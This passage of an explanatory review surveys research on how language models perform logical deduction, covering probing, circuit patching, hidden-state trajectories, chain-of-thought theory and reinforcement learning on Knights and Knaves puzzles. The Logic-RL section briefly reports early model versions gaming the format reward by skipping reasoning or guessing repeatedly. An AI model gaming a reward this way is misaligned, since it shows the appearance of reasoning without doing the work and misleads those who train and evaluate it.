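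A program extracted statements such as "Alice is not sitting on the right" from the model's written steps and compared them with the solution. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether each statement was correct, using the model's hidden states at the end of the statement. They put puzzles that differed only in names, colours or the order of clues in the same set, either training or test, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a puzzle. The classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time for most layers, and did best in the middle and later ones.

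This result is weaker evidence about deduction than it sounds. The labels record only whether a statement is true in the solution, so a lucky guess counts as correct. Atanas and Liu don't say what share of the statements were correct. If 80 per cent were, a classifier that always answered "correct" would do about as well as theirs. Their classifier is also a neural network with several layers, so it might solve part of a two-person puzzle itself.

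They also compared hidden states for matching lines in different solutions. In roughly layers 10 to 20, the same logical step with different names and colours produced more similar states than the same words in a logically different puzzle. In the earliest layers, similarity depended more on the words. This comparison uses no classifier, so it is better evidence that the middle layers represent something about the logic.

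Atanas and Liu point out that Llama wrote incorrect steps even though its hidden states seemed to mark them as incorrect. They didn't alter those states, so their experiment can't show whether the model uses the signal.

### The prompts that the analysis leaves out

Chen and colleagues looked for mechanisms only in pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly. Patching requires such pairs because otherwise there is no change of answer to trace. But the excluded pairs are the ones that would distinguish a consistent solver from an inconsistent one. The last column for each order is a consistency ratio, calculated as the share of pairs with both answers right divided by accuracy on the original prompts.

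| Model | Facts first: original right | Both right | Ratio | Facts last: original right | Both right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 0.87 | 74.2% | 53.9% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 0.88 | 74.4% | 52.8% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 0.60 | 60.3% | 37.0% | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 0.54 | 66.7% | 40.0% | 0.60 |

Random guessing would give a ratio of 0.50, so Llama and Mistral are not far above chance. Putting the facts last also leaves the logic unchanged, but it lowered the two Qwen models' scores by about 13 percentage points on the original prompts.

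With the facts first, nearly all of Qwen3-8B's failures were cases where the change should have reversed its answer but didn't. It got 88.2 per cent of the changed prompts right as well. Together with the figures in the table, this means that it got exactly one prompt right in about 24 per cent of pairs and neither in only 0.3 per cent. The right answers in a pair are always opposite, so getting exactly one right means giving the same answer to both. With the facts last, the model did this in about 46 per cent of pairs. A model that repeated the usual answer to a familiar expression would behave this way, but so would one that sometimes failed to retrieve the changed fact.

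Accuracy also varied widely between rules. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B correctly answered every original prompt based on De Morgan's laws but only 54.1 per cent of those based on "A and not A", which is false whatever A is. An analysis that averages over the correct pairs from all 11 rules can't explain that difference.

*RESCUE* (2026) located components of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that contribute to recurring reasoning errors, disabled them, and tested the models on reworded versions of the same problems. Accuracy rose for all ten combinations of model and error pattern, by an average of 15 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. At least some errors therefore come from components that interfere with an ability the model has, and this interference persists when the problems are reworded.

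All of these problems are tiny compared with a real logic puzzle. Atanas and Liu's two-person puzzles, for example, allow only four arrangements of seats and colours. Some problems are also easier than they look. In one of Chen and colleagues' two-step prompts, A is True, B is False, C is "A and B", D is True, and the question is whether "C or D" holds. Because D is True, the answer is the same whatever C is, so the model can skip the first step. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on two-step prompts than on one-step ones, scoring about 88 per cent compared with 86.

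The problems in the circuit studies by Hong, Chen, Nguyen and their colleagues also begin with facts that the prompt states outright. A Knights and Knaves puzzle gives no such facts, because any statement may be a lie. The solver has to draw its first conclusion from a statement without knowing whether it is true, so an attention head that looks up a given fact like "A is true" has none to retrieve.

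## Paths through representation space

Circuit studies trace one inference at a time through components that researchers must first identify. Other studies treat the changes in a model's hidden states as a path, regardless of which components produce them. This lets researchers compare whole arguments of a dozen steps or more. The boldest claim from this work is that the shape of the path depends on an argument's logic and not its wording.

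### Three kinds of walk

Researchers use "walk", "path" and "trajectory" for three different things. The first is the path that the last token's hidden states form across layers, with one point per layer. In the running example, this is the last token of "Therefore, A is a". The second is a path through the text, which researchers get by recording the state at one layer for each token or sentence. It grows as the model reads or writes. The third is a random walk over linked facts, which happens outside representation space. Its points are things such as countries, its links are facts about them, and each step follows a randomly chosen link.

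*Lines of Thought* (2024) reports that the paths different prompts take through a model's layers cluster in relatively few dimensions, and that a random process with a few fitted parameters approximates them well. The same prompt always produces the same path, and the random part of the approximation represents differences between prompts that the rest of it leaves out. Those differences include whatever separates "A is a knight" from "A is a knave", so a good overall fit doesn't explain how a model solves a puzzle.

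### Adding up paths between facts

In *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) used random walks to explain how a model can predict a fact that its training text never states. They worked with knowledge graphs, which are lists of links such as "Spain is located in Europe". To make training text, they started at a random entity, followed random links and wrote each link as a three-token sentence. Every entity and relation had its own new token, so a model couldn't draw on the meanings of familiar names. They trained a small transformer from scratch on these walks and tested whether it could complete links missing from the graph, such as "France is located in".

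Their proposed explanation is that the model adds up the evidence from many paths. A rule *h* is a sequence of relations, such as "neighbour of, then located in". A random walker who starts at entity *e₁* and follows the rule has some probability of ending at *e₂*, which is the total for all the paths that fit. The score of *e₂* as the answer for relation *r* is a weighted sum over rules:

$$S(e_2 \mid e_1, r) = \sum_h w_r(h)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)$$

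The weight *w_r(h)* measures how well the rule predicts that relation. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights to known facts, then turned the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula a language model uses for tokens.

Suppose the graph lists four neighbours of France: Spain, Italy, Germany and Brazil, which borders French Guiana. Each neighbour has five links, one of which gives its continent. Each path from France through a neighbour to its continent has probability 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.05. Three of these paths end in Europe and one in South America, so the rule gives Europe 0.15 and South America 0.05. If the rule has a weight of 1 and no other rule matters, the temperature of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues used makes Europe about 22,000 times as probable as South America.

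On the two smallest of their five graphs, the transformer's probabilities were generally closer to this weighted sum than to a sum that counted all rules equally, which suggests it had learned which rules were more reliable. The transformer was also at least about as accurate as the weighted sum, so the sum probably misses part of what the transformer learned. On a graph of countries where the right answer was always three links away, a model trained on shorter walks still had some success. Wang and colleagues call their account one of many valid ways to explain the results.

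The sum-of-paths explanation shows how predicting text can lead to a conclusion that no text contains. But a sum of paths works like a vote, so it would give the wrong continent for a country whose neighbours are mostly on another continent. In a logic puzzle, a single violated clue rules out an arrangement, however many paths lead to it. The transformer also learned its links during training, whereas each new puzzle supplies its own links.

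### The same argument in eighty versions

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, studied paths through a text. To separate the logic of an argument from its subject matter, they had GPT-5 write 30 logical structures in symbols, each with 8 to 16 steps. GPT-5 then rewrote each structure for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, making 80 versions of each. The full set has 2,430 texts, presumably because it includes the 30 symbolic originals.

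The table gives five steps of a nine-step argument in two of its versions, slightly shortened. The arrow means "if … then".

| Step | Logical form | Weather | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | If moisture converges over the city, thunderclouds develop | If the firm's interest cover is above 3, it can pay its interest |
| 2 | B → C | If thunderclouds develop, heavy rain occurs | If the firm can pay its interest, the bank will approve a loan |
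| 5 | A | Moisture is converging over the city | The firm's interest cover is above 3 |
| 6 | B, from 1 and 5 | Thunderclouds develop | The firm can pay its interest |
| 7 | C, from 2 and 6 | Heavy rain occurs | The bank will approve a loan |

The researchers fed the finished texts to five Qwen models (0.5 to 4 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion weights). For each step they averaged the last layer's hidden states over the step's tokens, so a nine-step argument became nine points. Each point also reflects the earlier steps, because attention heads bring information forward from them.

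### Position, velocity and curvature

The position *y_t* is the point for step *t*. The velocity is the difference between successive points, and so records how the state changes from one step to the next. Menger curvature measures how sharply the path bends at a point. It is 1/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the circle through that point and its two neighbours:

$$v_t = y_{t+1} - y_t, \qquad \kappa_t = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{2\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta_t}}{\lVert y_{t+1} - y_{t-1} \rVert}$$

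Here θ_t is the angle between the velocity into the point and the velocity out of it.

A path through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) has velocities (1,0) and (0,1). These are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0, and the first and last points are √2 apart. The curvature is therefore 2/√2 = √2, or about 1.41. The circle through the three points has a radius of about 0.71, and 1/0.71 gives the same answer.

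Adding 10 to every coordinate would change all the positions but not the velocities or the curvature. Rotating the path would change the positions and velocities but not the curvature. Zhou and colleagues expected a new topic or language to roughly shift or rotate the whole path, while the logic kept its curvature the same.

They compared texts with the same logic, the same topic or the same language. For position and velocity they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For curvature they used the correlation between the two series of values. They also repeated the test with the steps of each argument in random order. These are the averages for Qwen3 0.6B:

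| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, shuffled | Same topic, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Position depends mainly on the language, and a shared topic matters slightly more than shared logic. For velocity and curvature, shared logic matters most. Shuffling the steps nearly eliminates the effect of shared logic on velocity and curvature but changes position little. The other five models gave similar results, with curvature correlations between 0.46 and 0.58 for shared logic and no higher than 0.13 for shared topic.

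Zhou and colleagues think this counts against the parrot claim. A German text about thunderclouds and a Japanese one about bank loans have almost no words in common, so a model that only tracked which words occur together would be unlikely to process them similarly. Yet when the two texts have the same logic, the model's hidden states change more similarly than for two texts on the same topic with different logic. Zhou and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction, with the usual later training, can be enough for genuine understanding of language.

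### What else the versions share

The eighty versions of an argument share the same logic and also the same types of sentence in the same order. In both versions of the example, steps 1 and 2 are conditionals, step 5 is a plain statement, and step 6 is a conclusion that refers back to steps 1 and 5. German marks the conditionals with "wenn … dann", as English does with "if … then". A model that responded only to the type of each sentence would change its state at the same places in every version, and its paths would have similar bends.

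Shuffling the steps doesn't settle the matter, because it disrupts both the argument and the sequence of sentence types. It is also an odd test of logic, since what follows from a set of premises doesn't depend on their order.

A better control would keep the sentence types and change the logic. For example, "If A then B, if B then C, A, therefore C" is valid, while "If A then B, if C then B, A, therefore C" uses the same sentence types but is invalid. If the two produced clearly different paths in every topic and language, sentence type couldn't explain the difference. Without such a comparison, the study doesn't show that the models represent validity, but it does show that they represent something more abstract than vocabulary, which is evidence against the crudest version of the parrot claim.

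The models also only read arguments that GPT-5 had already worked out, without having to find a step or answer a question. Zhou and colleagues say that because they didn't study generation, they can't meaningfully relate their measures to accuracy. The curvature correlation for shared logic was 0.52 in the oldest model, with half a billion weights, and 0.58 in Llama 3, with 8 billion. Zhou and colleagues take this stability across a sixteenfold difference in size as a sign of a general law, but it also makes the measure unlikely to explain why some models solve puzzles that others can't.

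The paper has "flowing logics" in its title, and its theory treats the points as samples from a smooth curve. Zhou and colleagues concede that nobody can rigorously verify this, since text comes in separate pieces, and they don't claim that the model computes in continuous time. At the level of single tokens, the path looks jagged. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, analysed more than 25,000 paths from two Llama models and found that the cosine between one movement and the next averaged about −0.4, which means that each movement tends to partly reverse the one before. Points drawn independently from the same cloud would give about −0.5. Anderson is a single author at a small company, and nothing else in this section depends on the result. The result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' findings, since averaging over a whole step removes most of the zigzag.

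Zhou and colleagues say that graph-based accounts, such as Wang and colleagues', can't capture the continuous movement they observe. But the two accounts describe different things, and both could be true of the same model. Its hidden states could follow a regular path through representation space while it weighs up paths between facts.

### Longer answers make less direct paths

When a model writes its own solution, the length of the path becomes a problem. Harder problems usually lead to longer solutions, and length alone changes most measures of shape. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, demonstrated this with directness, the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled:

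$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

For the path through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), directness is √2/2, or about 0.71. A walker who takes 100 equal steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, so directness is about 0.1. After 400 steps the distance is about 20, so directness has halved even though the walker is moving in the same way. If a model writes four times as much on hard problems, its path will look less direct simply because it is longer.

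Gjølbye and colleagues tested six reasoning models, each paired with an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and satisfiability. The satisfiability problems came from SATBench, a set of puzzles that a program generates from SAT formulas. The formulas in this study had 4 to 45 clauses. To measure difficulty on one scale within each subject, they ran 32 models and fitted an ability θ for each model and a difficulty *b* for each problem, so that the odds of a right answer are *e*^(θ − *b*) to 1.

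Before correcting for length, harder problems had less direct paths. For the reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73. The researchers then estimated how directness depends on the logarithm of length, subtracted that effect, and correlated what remained with difficulty. After this correction, the sign reversed, and harder problems tended to have more direct paths for a given length. The table gives the median corrected correlations.

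| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The reasoning models differ clearly from the ordinary ones on programming, but barely on satisfiability, the subject closest to logic puzzles. On satisfiability, a second measure, the variability of curvature, had the same median corrected correlation with difficulty in both groups, −0.07. The shape of the paths therefore varied with difficulty in much the same way, though the paths themselves may have differed.

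The two groups weren't equally good at these problems. On the satisfiability scale, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an ability of 1.21, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model in its pair, so its odds of answering any given problem correctly were about 2.5 times as high. These measures of path shape don't detect whatever makes it the better solver. The test of success was also more lenient than the standard for consistent solvers, since a model only had to say whether a solution existed.

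The effect of the correction depends on its form, and Gjølbye and colleagues found that the choice of form affected directness more than it affected the variability of curvature. They also had to infer where an ordinary model's reasoning ended and its answer began, because only the reasoning models mark the boundary. They describe their results as a geometric association, not a mechanism. The length problem matters less when Zhou and colleagues compare versions of an argument, because all the versions have the same number of steps.

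### Predicting a right answer from its path

Several studies from 2026 answer part of the objection about accuracy by relating the path to whether the model gets the problem right. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen right solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, 2026) studied three versions of one 8-billion-weight Llama model, mainly on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model labelled its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and they recorded the hidden state just before each label. They trained their predictor on solutions to the 7,473 training problems and tested it on the 1,319 test problems.

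Right and wrong solutions began alike but differed more by the end. The average distance between the first two points was 170.1 for right solutions and 169.8 for wrong ones, while the average distance between the last step and the answer was 115.0 for right solutions and 101.6 for wrong ones. A predictor of correctness that used the end of the path reached an AUC of 0.87 at the best layer, compared with about 0.63 using early steps. Solution length explains little of the predictor's accuracy. The number of steps alone gave an AUC of 0.65, and the predictor still reached about 0.85 when the researchers balanced right and wrong solutions by length.

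The predictor generalized poorly. Its AUC fell to 0.73 on harder mathematics problems, and to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the output format was left open. It also uses the model's state just before the answer, when the answer may already be determined.

Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, looked for an earlier signal of success. They took 86 mathematics problems, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest, and had Qwen2.5 models of three sizes each generate three solutions per problem, for 258 solutions per model. Features such as average position and speed, computed from the first 20 per cent of a solution's tokens, predicted success with an AUC of 0.88 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.88 for the largest.

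Much of this may come from the choice of problems. The largest model got 96 per cent of the easy solutions right and 48 per cent of the hard ones. Based on the accuracies Masoomi and colleagues report, a predictor given only whether a problem was easy or hard would score about 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80 for the three models. For the middle model, this is higher than the path's score. They also found that hard problems produced paths spread over more dimensions, but Gjølbye and colleagues showed that length distorts measures of dimension too.

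He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*. They sampled 32 attempts at every problem from each of four models and trained a predictor on the hidden states about 15 per cent of the way through each attempt. They measured the predictor both across all problems together and between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The logic puzzles in their test ask for the order of three objects, like a smaller version of the five-book puzzle. The table shows the average AUC over the four models.

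| Problems | Across problems | Within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Three-object logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Among solutions to the same logic puzzle, the early predictor did little better than chance at separating right from wrong. It had mostly learned which puzzles the model tends to get right. In a test on GSM8K, He and colleagues cut solutions short and made two of the models answer immediately. When stopped early, the models almost never gave the right answer, even though a predictor could already predict fairly well whether the finished solution would be right.

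A signal that distinguishes hard puzzles from easy ones can help explain why a model fails on the same puzzles every time. Explaining why it solves a puzzle on eight attempts and fails on two requires a signal that distinguishes successful from failed attempts at that puzzle. Sun and colleagues pooled their problems, so their AUC doesn't show how well their predictor would do this.

He and colleagues trained a second predictor for that purpose. They divided each solution into phases by progress and compared right with wrong attempts only within the same problem and phase. In the last phase, the path separated right from wrong attempts at the same logic puzzle with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.94 across the four models. The state immediately before the answer, read in the ordinary way, gave 0.65 to 0.92, so part of this signal is probably the answer itself.

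### Steering the path

If a path matters for the answer, changing it should change the answer in a predictable way. Sun and colleagues averaged the hidden states of correct solutions at each step to get an ideal path. When a new solution strayed too far from it, they nudged the hidden state back. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 per cent on six-step GSM8K problems and from 67.7 to 75.4 per cent on seven-step ones. The percentages fit groups of 171 and 65 problems, which would make the net gains 13 and 5 problems. Accuracy barely changed on shorter problems.

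They also tried using their predictor to correct mistakes, which was evidently much harder than detecting them. When the predictor flagged an answer the model was about to give, they made the model write another step. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions flagged but made 14 right ones wrong, a net gain of 12 problems out of 1,319.

He and colleagues steered a Llama model in the directions that separated right attempts from wrong ones. Their percentages fit 150 problems from GSM8K, 150 from MATH-500 and 75 logic puzzles, which gives these counts:

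| Problems | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 119 of 150 | 12 | 4 | 127 |
| MATH-500 | 63 of 150 | 11 | 3 | 71 |
| Three-object logic puzzles | 56 of 75 | 11 | 10 | 57 |

On the mathematics problems, the steering corrected about three times as many answers as it spoiled, which is some evidence that the directions carry information about quality. On the logic puzzles, it changed 21 answers for a net gain of one correct answer. Sampling a second answer to each puzzle would also be expected to correct about as many answers as it spoiled. The steering clearly affected the model's answers to the puzzles, but this result gives little reason to think it improved the deduction.

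Gjølbye and colleagues had less success with a different intervention. They pushed hidden states along a direction that a probe could use to predict a problem's difficulty, but stronger pushes didn't produce correspondingly larger changes in the path's shape.

### When a path explains an answer

Every answer a network gives, right or wrong, has a path, so finding a path doesn't explain the answer by itself. Finding that similar arguments have similar paths doesn't explain it either. Curvature is a particularly weak explanation because it doesn't depend on which way a path turns. The path through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,−1) is the mirror image of the earlier example and has the same curvature. If one path led to "A is a knight" and the other to "A is a knave", we couldn't use curvature to distinguish them.

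A path begins to explain an answer when it supports predictions that could turn out false. In the running example, a researcher might claim that one movement in the hidden state records that A and B are of different kinds, and that a later one records that B has lied. If so, replacing the later movement with its counterpart from the changed puzzle should change the answer from "A is a knight" to "A is a knave", while an equally large change in an unrelated direction should not. These results should hold with new names and a new order of clues, and the movement should be missing or different when the model fails the same puzzle.

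Kniazev and Fijalkow came close to this with a patching experiment on their Sudoku model, but none of the path studies has done the equivalent for a logic puzzle. Zhou and colleagues only describe paths. The interventions by Sun and colleagues and by He and colleagues do change answers, but the directions they use represent similarity to a successful solution rather than any particular deduction. A full explanation would also identify the circuits that move the state.

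When a model writes out its solution, the written text may also account for some of the progress that seems to come from the path through representation space.

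## Written steps as memory, search and checking

When a model writes out its solution, the text can store results that the model has too few layers to compute in a single pass. This helps more when more of a puzzle's deductions rely on earlier ones.

### How much one token can compute

In a network with *L* layers, information goes through at most *L* rounds of processing before the model produces a token. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but doesn't add rounds.

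Some long problems need few rounds. Suppose A, a knight, says that B is a knave, B says that C is a knave, and so on through a hundred people. Each statement means that two neighbours are of different kinds, so the last person's kind depends only on whether the number of statements is odd or even. A network can count them all at once. In other problems, a solver apparently has to apply the steps one after another. For example, if five people swap houses a hundred times, following instructions such as "the people in houses 1 and 3 swap", the outcome depends on the order of the swaps.

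*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on a similar problem. The researchers gave small transformers a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, picked at random from a set of 60, and asked for the single rearrangement with the same overall effect. During training the models received the correct running result at every position, so a lack of guidance can't explain their failures. A two-layer model tracked about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. These limits exceed the number of layers, presumably because one layer can combine several neighbouring rearrangements in parallel.

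### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve if it may write *t* tokens before answering a question of *n* tokens. Their main result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t* written tokens, and TIME(*t*) is the set that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can solve in about *t* steps. The left side holds because a transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token per machine step. The right side means that a Turing machine can solve any problem in CoT(*t*) in about *t*² + *n*² steps, which limits what the transformer can do. The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The table gives the consequences.

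| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those that circuits of fixed depth can solve, a class called TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most those that need very little memory, so perhaps hardly more than before |
| Proportional to *n* | At least everything a finite-state machine can decide |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

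A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. A machine of this kind can solve the house-swapping problem with 120 states, one for each arrangement of five people. When the transformer writes out its steps, it records the arrangement after each swap, so it needs only the latest arrangement and the next instruction to work out the next arrangement.

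Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything a circuit with *T* logic gates can. They also trained transformers on three tasks that seem to require working in sequence, including combining a series of rearrangements. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out their steps, but without those steps they needed many more layers or failed altogether.

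Both results depend on idealized transformers. For the left side of their formula, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a head spreads its attention evenly over some positions and ignores all others, that a position can't attend to itself, and that the network has a more flexible form of normalization than usual. Their numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, as on real hardware, but let the hidden states grow slowly instead. Changing the normalization alone can drastically alter what a transformer can express, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The claim that transformers without written steps can't solve certain problems also depends on unproved conjectures about circuits, which most experts believe. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not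 find them.

The last row of the table implies that a transformer with enough written steps can carry out forward chaining, the procedure that BERT failed to learn from examples, on problems of any size, because forward chaining takes polynomial time. But no known method solves every satisfiability (SAT) problem in polynomial time. If none exists, as most computer scientists believe, no transformer can solve them all with polynomially many written steps. Its text would have to grow exponentially on the hardest problems, as a conventional solver's running time does.

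### The running puzzle as a search

In the running example, A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". A written solution by trial and error might go as follows:

1. Assume that B is a knight.
2. Then B's statement is true, so A is a knight too.
3. Then A's statement is true, so B is a knave. This contradicts line 1.
4. Retract the assumption. B is a knave.
5. That makes A's statement true, so A is a knight.
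6. Check: A is a knight and told the truth. B is a knave and lied about both being knights.

Each line needs only one short inference from the clues and a line or two above it. The clues give attention heads no established fact to look up, an obstacle that the circuit studies left open. Line 1 deals with this by adding such a fact, "B is a knight", to the text.

The model also has to track which lines depend on the assumption. After line 4, line 2 is no longer justified, but the heads can still attend to it. Relying on it would do no harm here, because A turns out to be a knight anyway. In a larger puzzle, a leftover conclusion could make the answer wrong.

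### A transformer built to solve 3-SAT

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, proved that a transformer can carry out this kind of search on 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause lists three alternatives. Any SAT problem can be rewritten in this form. For any number of variables and clauses, they showed how to set the weights of a seven-layer transformer so that it always decides correctly whether a solution exists. The transformer writes its assumptions, deductions and retractions as it goes.

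Their construction turns each clause into a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each variable and one for its negation. The network compares this list with a second list that marks which alternatives the current assignment has not yet made false. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the number of alternatives that remain open. For the running example, with *a* for "A is a knight" and *b* for "B is a knight", the counts are:

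| Clause | Entries for *a*, *b*, ¬*a*, ¬*b* | Open after assuming *b* | Open after adding *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ∨ *b* | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ¬*a* ∨ ¬*b* | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* ∨ ¬*b* | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only one alternative in a clause is open and the assignment hasn't already settled it, that alternative must hold, which is how the network deduces *a* from the last clause. If none is open, there is a contradiction, so the network has to retract *b* after adding *a*. A single attention head can do this comparison for every clause at once, so the number of written steps depends on the number of variables, not on the number of clauses.

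In the worst case, the network writes *p* · 2^(*p*+1) steps for a formula with *p* variables, or about 42 million steps for 20 variables. On the formulas Pan and colleagues tried, the text never exceeded 8*p* · 2^(0.08*p*) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables, because deduction removed most of the guessing. This limit still grows exponentially, and if it held at 200 variables, it would be about 100 million tokens.

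The team then wrote software that turns such a construction into actual weights. The resulting network made no errors on 102,000 random test formulas with 4 to 20 variables. The formulas had about 4.26 clauses per variable, a ratio at which solvable and unsolvable formulas are both common. A third of them came in pairs that differ in a single alternative, only one of which has a solution, so a shortcut like BERT's rule counting would not help. The network's weights fix a maximum problem size, so larger formulas need a new network.

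### Learning the same procedure

Programming a transformer to search is easier than getting it to learn the procedure. Pan and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 70 and 160 million weights on 500,000 worked examples from a solver, using formulas with 6 to 10 variables for some models and 11 to 15 for others. The models were more than 99 per cent accurate at deciding whether new formulas of the same sizes had a solution, even when those formulas were generated by a different method from the training examples. BERT had failed that kind of test, but it wrote no intermediate steps.

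When problems had more variables than those in training, the models' accuracy fell drastically. Unfamiliar variable names didn't cause the drop, because the researchers had shuffled the names so that every model saw all 20 during training. Pan and colleagues think the failure fits their theory, since the size of the network they construct depends on the number of variables. But the theory doesn't explain why accuracy fell just past the largest training size. The programmed network handled every size from 4 to 20 with one set of weights, so the trained models probably failed to learn a general procedure that a transformer can represent.

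### Turning an occasional success into a regular one

Worked examples from a solver are not the only way to train a model to search. Reinforcement learning requires only a program that can check the final answer. The model makes several attempts at a puzzle, the program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable. A common method, which Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, compares each attempt with the others at the same puzzle:

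$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the score of attempt *i*, and the result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt's tokens. If one of eight attempts is right, the right one gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. A model therefore has to solve a puzzle occasionally before this training can make it solve the puzzle regularly.

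Training can make a model much more consistent without teaching it a new method, by leading it to use a reliable one more often. Suppose a model guesses in 90 per cent of its attempts and is right 10 per cent of the time, while in the other attempts it works through the cases and is right 95 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 18.5 per cent. If training leads it to work through the cases every time, its accuracy rises to 95 per cent. If the chance of success is the same for every puzzle, the probability of eight successes in a row (pass^8) rises from less than one in 700,000 to 66 per cent.

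*Logic-RL* trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model in this way on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people. A fully correct answer earned 2 points and a partly wrong one lost 1.5, so the model got no credit for being right about most of the people. A separate point depended on the format, and the researchers had to tighten the format rules repeatedly because early versions of the model earned points without reasoning, such as by skipping the steps or guessing over and over.

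| People in the puzzle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy after training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The model reached an accuracy of 0.67 on eight-person puzzles without training on any, so it learned something that carries over to a slightly larger size. But that accuracy is far from consistent, and pass^8, the chance of solving a puzzle in all of eight attempts, could be as low as 0.04.

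Over the first 1,000 training steps, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. The model increasingly checked its conclusions and tried alternatives, although it had been given no examples of how to do so. These behaviors appeared gradually, and some were present after ten steps. *Logic-RL* reports that longer answers weren't reliably better, so the added length alone doesn't explain the increase in accuracy.

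### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing abilities more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but over tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then solved more problems at least once. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' solutions were already within the base models' range, and that training narrowed that range.

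Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts, so the researchers read the model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. For 24 of these, at least one solution was valid.

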